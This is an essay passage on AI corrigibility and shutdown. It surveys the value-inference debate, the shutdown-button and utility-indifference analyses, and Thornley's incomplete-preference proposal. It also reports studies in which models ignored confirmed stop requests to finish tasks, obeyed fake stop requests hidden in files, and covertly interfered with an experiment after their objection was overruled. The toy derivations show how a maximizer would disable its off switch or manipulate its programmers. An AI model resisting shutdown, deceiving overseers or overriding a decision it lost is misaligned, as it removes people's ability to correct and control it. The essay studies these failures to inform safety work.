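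In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett concluded that part of the alignment problem had turned out easier than MIRI expected. He accepted that MIRI's researchers had always expected an advanced AI to understand human values. But he argued that they had also expected difficulty in getting an explicit function that people could consult to find out how good any outcome is. He thought GPT-4 already came close to providing one, because anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get an answer about as sensible as an ordinary person's. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes.

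Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He thought the hard part was getting values into the machine's own preferences, and that the complexity of those values mattered because it made this harder. Another participant compared Barnett's function to a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers what is good. Such a program is short and gives access to human values, but it does nothing to align a machine. Barnett's defenders answered that a stranger on the phone would be slow and know little about the decision, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision.

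Barnett seems right that machines can now make everyday judgements about values, and the phone comparison understates how useful that is. But his critics are right that this ability does not determine what the machine will do. A model that can infer the guest's reward has a reward and a planner of its own, or something like them, and researchers have to infer those from its behaviour too.

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) adds language models to the kind of inference that Baker and his colleagues studied. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), a language model picked out the features that seemed to matter in people's choices. Predictions of further choices were better with these features than with an equal number of random ones, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. For films, however, people preferred written summaries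 of their tastes that did nothing to improve the predictions. So people's approval of a machine's account of what they want is weak evidence that the account is accurate.

Other researchers have tried to infer what the models themselves prefer. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven models chose between pairs of outcomes, and a ranking fitted to each model's answers correctly predicted 94.4% of the answers left out of the fit. But the paper also reports a gap between such preferences and behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a gap too, in games where a model could gain at its partner's expense. Across all the models and games, the models took more for themselves than their answers to questions had implied. Short-sighted planning cannot explain the difference, because the comparison used the final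 round, when there were no later rounds to plan for. These findings support Yudkowsky's distinction, since a model that describes fair conduct may not practise it.

### Whether human accuracy is enough

People's everyday success at inferring each other's wishes shows that a machine with suitable assumptions could do this well enough to be useful. But human accuracy might not be enough for a machine with much more power. A system that made ten decisions a day for each of a million people, and was right 95% of the time, would make half a million mistakes a day. Copies of one model would also tend to misjudge the same unusual people in the same way.

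A powerful system could also change the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a program that shows people manipulative adverts and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. They also mention far more extreme methods, including drugs and brain surgery. A host has little power of this kind, and if she brings the wrong drink, the guest can tell her right away and she can fetch the other one.

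## Corrigibility: accepting correction without a formal guarantee

A host who brings the wrong drink can put it right because she lets her guest correct her. A machine that has misjudged what people want may have a reason to resist correction. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, even though most goals would lead an ideally rational agent to resist. The paper's other authors were Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong. A corrigible agent must do at least four things:

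1. It tolerates its programmers' attempts to change it or switch it off, and preferably helps.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive them.
3. It repairs safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least reports the fault.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds new systems, which must be corrigible too.

Soares and colleagues thought that failure to achieve this would be reason enough to abandon a project. They wanted an agent with no incentive to resist correction, because one that had the incentive but was restrained might find a way to resist that its designers had overlooked. They compared restraining such an agent to building a cooler into a toaster that burns bread, to counteract the heat.

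People come with no such guarantee, yet they submit to surgeons, referees and election results.

### Why a maximizer guards its off switch

Suppose a machine runs a factory and values only the factory's output. It expects to make 100 units if it stays on and none if it shuts down, and it thinks there is a 30% chance that its programmers will press the shutdown button. If it leaves the button alone, it expects 70 units. If it disables the button, it loses 5 units of output but expects to make the other 95, so it disables the button. It would do this even without a fear of death. Telling it that its programmers meant to give it a different goal would not change its decision, because it values output and not their intentions.

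The programmers could credit the machine with r units for shutting down when they press the button. Leaving the button alone would be worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × r. Disabling it would still be worth 95, which is more than leaving it alone when r is below about 83. The machine could also spend 5 units on getting the programmers to press the button, perhaps by alarming them. That would be worth r − 5, the most of the three options when r is above about 107.

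| Price of tampering | Disables the button if the credit is below | Gets it pressed if the credit is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 83.3 | 107.1 |
| 1 unit | 96.7 | 101.4 |
| 0.1 units | 99.7 | 100.1 |

The easier tampering becomes, the more exact the credit has to be, and if tampering takes no effort, the credit must be exactly 100. The right credit also changes with the expected output. If a large order raises that output to 150 units, a credit of 100 is too low again. Soares and colleagues prove general versions of both results, and point out that an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown would no longer be indifferent if it won the lottery.

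### Utility indifference

Armstrong had proposed a technique called utility indifference, which keeps adjusting the credit. Let N be the agent's normal goal and S a goal that rewards shutting down safely. If nobody presses the button, the agent's utility is N. If somebody does, it is S + f(a), where a is the action the agent took beforehand and

f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a].

E is the expected value. The first term adds what the agent would have expected to achieve if nobody had pressed the button, and the second subtracts what it expects to gain from shutting down. The agent then always assigns the same expected value to the button being pressed and not being pressed, so it will not give up any amount of N to make a press more or less likely. Once somebody has pressed the button, f(a) is a constant that no longer affects the agent's choices, and the agent does what S rewards.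 Soares and colleagues prove that, in a simple model with two actions and one observation, such an agent shuts down when it should.

The agent will also write software that ignores the shutdown signal, which violates the fourth condition. Suppose it is writing software to control construction machinery, and a version that obeys the signal would take a minute longer to write. Machines that keep running after a shutdown are very bad according to S, but f(a) fully offsets that loss, so even the smallest gain in N is enough for the agent to choose the version that ignores the signal.

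The second failure arises because the agent plans as though nobody will press the button. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to it if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so that watching the toss has an expected value of 5. The agent could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then go unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the expected value of N given no press is 10, and the agent builds the arm. It treats a commitment to shut down after bad luck as if that prevented the bad luck. An agent that could not reach the button might instead commit to doing damage after tails, so that its programmers would press it.

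Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the second failure, but they saw the first as fundamental to the method. They also had no good definition of shutting down. For example, a machine halfway through constructing a building could endanger people nearby if it stopped abruptly. They stressed that the button was a toy problem for studying correction in general, and suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximization.

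### People who accept correction

In a 2022 appendix, Alex Turner objected to starting work on corrigibility with formalisms. People are the only minds known to have wanted to be corrigible and helpful to one another, so he thought researchers should first ask how people come to want this. He and Quintin Pope gave the same advice about values in general.

Examples of people accepting correction are easy to find. A patient who agrees to a general anaesthetic lets near-strangers make her unconscious for several hours. George Washington gave up the American presidency in 1797, although no law limited him to two terms. Someone on her way to a party hands a friend her car keys and tells him not to return them that night, whatever she says. Soares and colleagues hoped for an agent that understands it may be flawed, but they were nowhere near being able to formalise this. The partygoer comes closest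 to such an agent, because she expects her judgement to get worse and arranges for somebody to overrule it.

None of these people is indifferent to the outcome. The patient cares whether she wakes up, and accepts the anaesthetic because she trusts the surgeon and wants the operation. So an agent can accept shutdown without an exact balance between its goals. This existence proof is sound, but it does not contradict the 2015 results, because they concern agents that maximise a fixed utility function.

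Dogs may be a second example. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it on request. The dog would rather eat the thing until its owner tells it to drop it. Thorstad argues that formal results about shutdown usually leave out this effect of requests on preferences. An urgent order to stop is evidence that something is going badly wrong, so a machine that cares about people should want to obey it. To show otherwise, Thorstad says, one would have to argue that machines will care so little about human wishes that they would cause a catastrophe even after an emphatic warning.

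Soares and colleagues describe a machine that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what satisfies them. It would accept evidence about whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist any attempt to stop it from drugging people. It would treat a complaint as information about how to pursue its goal, not as a reason to doubt the goal. Thorstad is right that the theorems do not establish that real machines will be like this. But his argument reassures a designer only if she already has good evidence that her machine has the right goals, and corrigibility is supposed to protect people when the goals are wrong.

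### Power, law and mutual dependence

The patient expects to wake up with the same values. She would almost certainly refuse an operation that would leave her healthy but indifferent to her children. Few people would accept a change to what they care about most, even if an expert sincerely called it a correction. People therefore fall short of the requirement where it matters most for AI, since developers who gave a machine the wrong goal will need to change that goal.

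The milder kinds of compliance also depend on other people. Yahya Jammeh, the president of the Gambia, lost an election in December 2016 and refused to accept the result. He left in January 2017, after troops from other West African countries entered the Gambia. Leaders who leave peacefully often do so from conviction, but they also know that officials and soldiers would probably stop obeying them if they stayed. The partygoer's plan works because her friend is sober and has the keys.

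Several recent works treat such arrangements as the main thing AI researchers can learn from human societies. *Alignment is social*, the abstract of a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that societies align people through formal and informal institutions that settle which behaviour is acceptable and bring people into line with it, rather than by giving them the same preferences. The speaker proposes training AI systems to understand such norms and to justify their actions in ways that hold up in debate, with human juries overseeing the systems. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) similarly treats misalignment as something to expect whenever one party delegates a task to another, and therefore alignment as a matter of continuing governance.

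*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, says that norms and institutions make it "tolerably safe" to delegate to people, and that AI systems are not yet subject to them. It also says that human supervisors have biased judgement and limited attention, disagree about values, are poor at working out what would otherwise have happened, and cannot check work beyond their expertise. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds the problem of how many AI agents one expert can oversee without tiring and making too many mistakes. It notes that researchers attribute a significant share of medical errors to the way senior practitioners supervise.

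Developers can stop, retrain or replace a model, which owns nothing and has no vote. In this respect they already have more control over AI than any employer has over staff, but that control could weaken as systems become more capable. A president needs thousands of people to carry out his orders, and each of them can refuse. A machine that could run its own computers and outwit its auditors would need far less cooperation, so people's ability to refuse, which limits human leaders without a formal guarantee, would fail in the situation where people most want corrigibility.

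### Preferences with gaps

Theorists often require a rational agent to have complete preferences, meaning that for any two options, it prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. People are a counterexample to this requirement too. Suppose Ana cannot choose between a job in Oslo and one in Lisbon, and still cannot choose after the Oslo employer raises its offer by €100 a year. If she had been exactly indifferent before, the extra €100 would have made her prefer Oslo, so her preferences seem to have a gap. Some philosophers reply that she has complete preferences but doesn't know what they are. Even if they are right, she can't act on preferences she doesn't know, and she can still pick a job and do it well.

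In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley bases a shutdown proposal on such gaps. The factory machine had complete preferences, so only an exact credit could make it neutral about shutdown. A gap is much more stable, because small changes on either side do not close it. Thornley therefore wants to train agents that have preferences between two courses of action only if both last equally long before shutdown. If the lengths differ, the agents have no preference and in practice choose at random. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also connects safe shutdown with incomplete preferences.

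Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent ignores how likely each length is when it compares its options. It behaves roughly like someone who is certain that nothing she does can affect when she will die. *Towards shutdownable agents* tests the idea on language models. In one question that shows the effect, an AI is summarising a legal case and can spend some of its time making a later shutdown more likely.

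| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just do the work | 65% | 3 | 9 | 5.1 |
| Try to delay shutdown | 25% | 1 | 7 | 5.5 |

An ordinary maximizer tries to delay shutdown because that scores 5.5 rather than 5.1. A neutral agent compares the scores separately for each length. Trying to delay shutdown loses two points at either length, so the agent does the work instead. Thornley argues that this holds almost whatever else the agent wants, even if it only wants paperclips.

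Ana's example only partly supports the proposal. Her gap would close if Oslo offered her a million euros, whereas Thornley's agents must have no preference however large the difference between the options becomes. Most people also clearly prefer a long life to a short one, so they have no gap where Thornley's agents need one. Thornley acknowledges that the proposed gap is far larger than any in human preferences but sees no reason why gaps should have a maximum size.

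A well-known objection is that someone could exploit an agent with gaps in its preferences. Suppose Ana holds the improved Oslo offer. She has no preference between that and Lisbon, so she might swap it for Lisbon. She also has no preference between Lisbon and the original Oslo offer, so she might swap again and end up €100 a year worse off. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. A capable agent might notice the danger and fill in its preferences, which could once again give it a reason to resist shutdown. Thornley replies that the agent can make a plan and stick to it. After giving up the improved offer, Ana would refuse the original one. Some philosophers consider it irrational to let past choices matter in this way, but an engineer only needs it to be possible, and people do it all the time. It is much less certain that an agent that can rewrite itself would keep to such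 a policy.

Thorstad makes the more practical objection that neutrality can make an agent perform poorly. In a simple game, an agent collects coins and can press a button to make the game last longer. A neutral agent extends the game only about half the time, even if doing so would let it collect a thousand times as many coins. Thorstad calls this loss of performance a high safety tax. It matters most when a machine is supposed to decide for itself how long to work, and much less when people decide.

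The training method in *Towards shutdownable agents* reduces the reward each time an agent picks a length it has already picked in the same series of tasks. The agent cannot see its earlier picks, so the best it can do is choose at random. The researchers trained four language models this way, using 2,048 questions about when to shut down and how good a piece of work to deliver. On 500 questions about new kinds of task, the models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for randomness, where 1 is an even split, compared with less than 0.06 after ordinary training. They still nearly always chose the better piece of work. On questions like the one about the legal case, they gave up quality to influence shutdown 5 to 20 percentage points less often than models with ordinary training, and 17 to 27 points less often when influencing shutdown brought only a small benefit. These results are encouraging, but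 the models were only answering questions about imagined shutdowns.

### Whether current models stop when told

Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported in 2025 that some models interfered with their own shutdown to finish a set of maths problems. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* investigates why. The researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to keep requesting problems and to submit its answers at the end. Partway through, it received a notice that its next request would shut it down. They counted the model as compliant only if it made that request immediately.

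It did so in 7% of 1,000 runs. When the researchers warned it in the instructions that it must allow a shutdown, it complied in 84%. When they added that shutdown took priority over everything else and explained how to comply, it complied in 100%, even if they also told it that a newer model would replace it. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time when given the same clarified instructions. The researchers concluded that confusion about priorities explained the behaviour better than a drive to survive.

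A commenter on their post disagreed about what this means, arguing that the model had apparently recognised that shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, and that the clear instruction merely outweighed this reason to avoid shutdown. Developers cannot write an instruction against every harmful step that might help with a task. Another participant answered that a model trying to complete one assigned task gives no evidence of a general tendency to preserve itself. Both readings fit the data, but the factory machine has no survival drive either, so the absence of one is not very reassuring.

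A much larger test came in October 2026. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, inserted requests to stop into recordings of AI agents at work and asked seven models what to do next. The models could check a digital signature to verify that a request came from the operator. In 63,000 trials, they failed to comply with 0.8% of requests in a set of bug-fixing tasks, 1.4% in recorded sessions with software developers and 3.6% in command-line tasks. In a smaller set of trials, the researchers removed the signature check. They also hid fake requests in files that the agents read as they worked; the right response to these was to carry on. The table gives the results for the command-line tasks.

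| Model | Ignored a real request, signature check available | Ignored a real request, no check | Obeyed a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

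Without the signature check, models that seldom ignored real requests tended to obey fake ones. A bank clerk has the same difficulty when a caller claims to be the head of security, and banks handle it with passwords and callbacks. The signature serves the same purpose, which suggests that some human institutions have simple technical equivalents.

In the developer sessions, about 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was real. The models' stated reason was often that the task came first or was nearly finished. Kimi received a warning about its token budget that included an order to stop, and decided to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Office workers who finish an email during a fire alarm do much the same. Most of these failures would probably be harmless, but a machine that puts its task before a confirmed order to stop does not meet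 even the first condition of corrigibility.

### Objecting without resisting

Models may also override people on moral grounds. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put twelve models in a fictional AI company, where each had objected to an experiment on another model to protect that model's welfare. The project lead had heard the objection and decided to go ahead. In 20 runs per model, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment 19 times and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered 13 times and GPT-5.5 seven times, always openly. Kimi K2.6 was the only other model to conceal its interference, which it did once. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so these figures show that such behaviour happens but not how common it is in ordinary use.

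Many people would admire an engineer who openly halted an experiment she thought was wrong. Human moral character includes this readiness to defy authority for a good cause, which makes it only partly a good model for corrigibility, because a machine with mistaken values might be equally confident that its cause was good.

AI companies now ask their models for something more restrained. OpenAI has its models follow a chain of command in which the company's rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. In passages of its constitution that Lynch and colleagues quote, Anthropic tells Claude not to sabotage tasks, secretly hold back effort or deceive those it answers to. Claude may argue against a decision through legitimate channels and decline to take part in work it finds abhorrent, but it should not undermine people's ability to oversee and correct it. The nearest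 human equivalent is a conscientious objector who refuses to fight but does not damage the army's equipment. In the fictional company, a model that met this standard could have refused to run the experiment and told the project lead why, but it would have left the decision to her.
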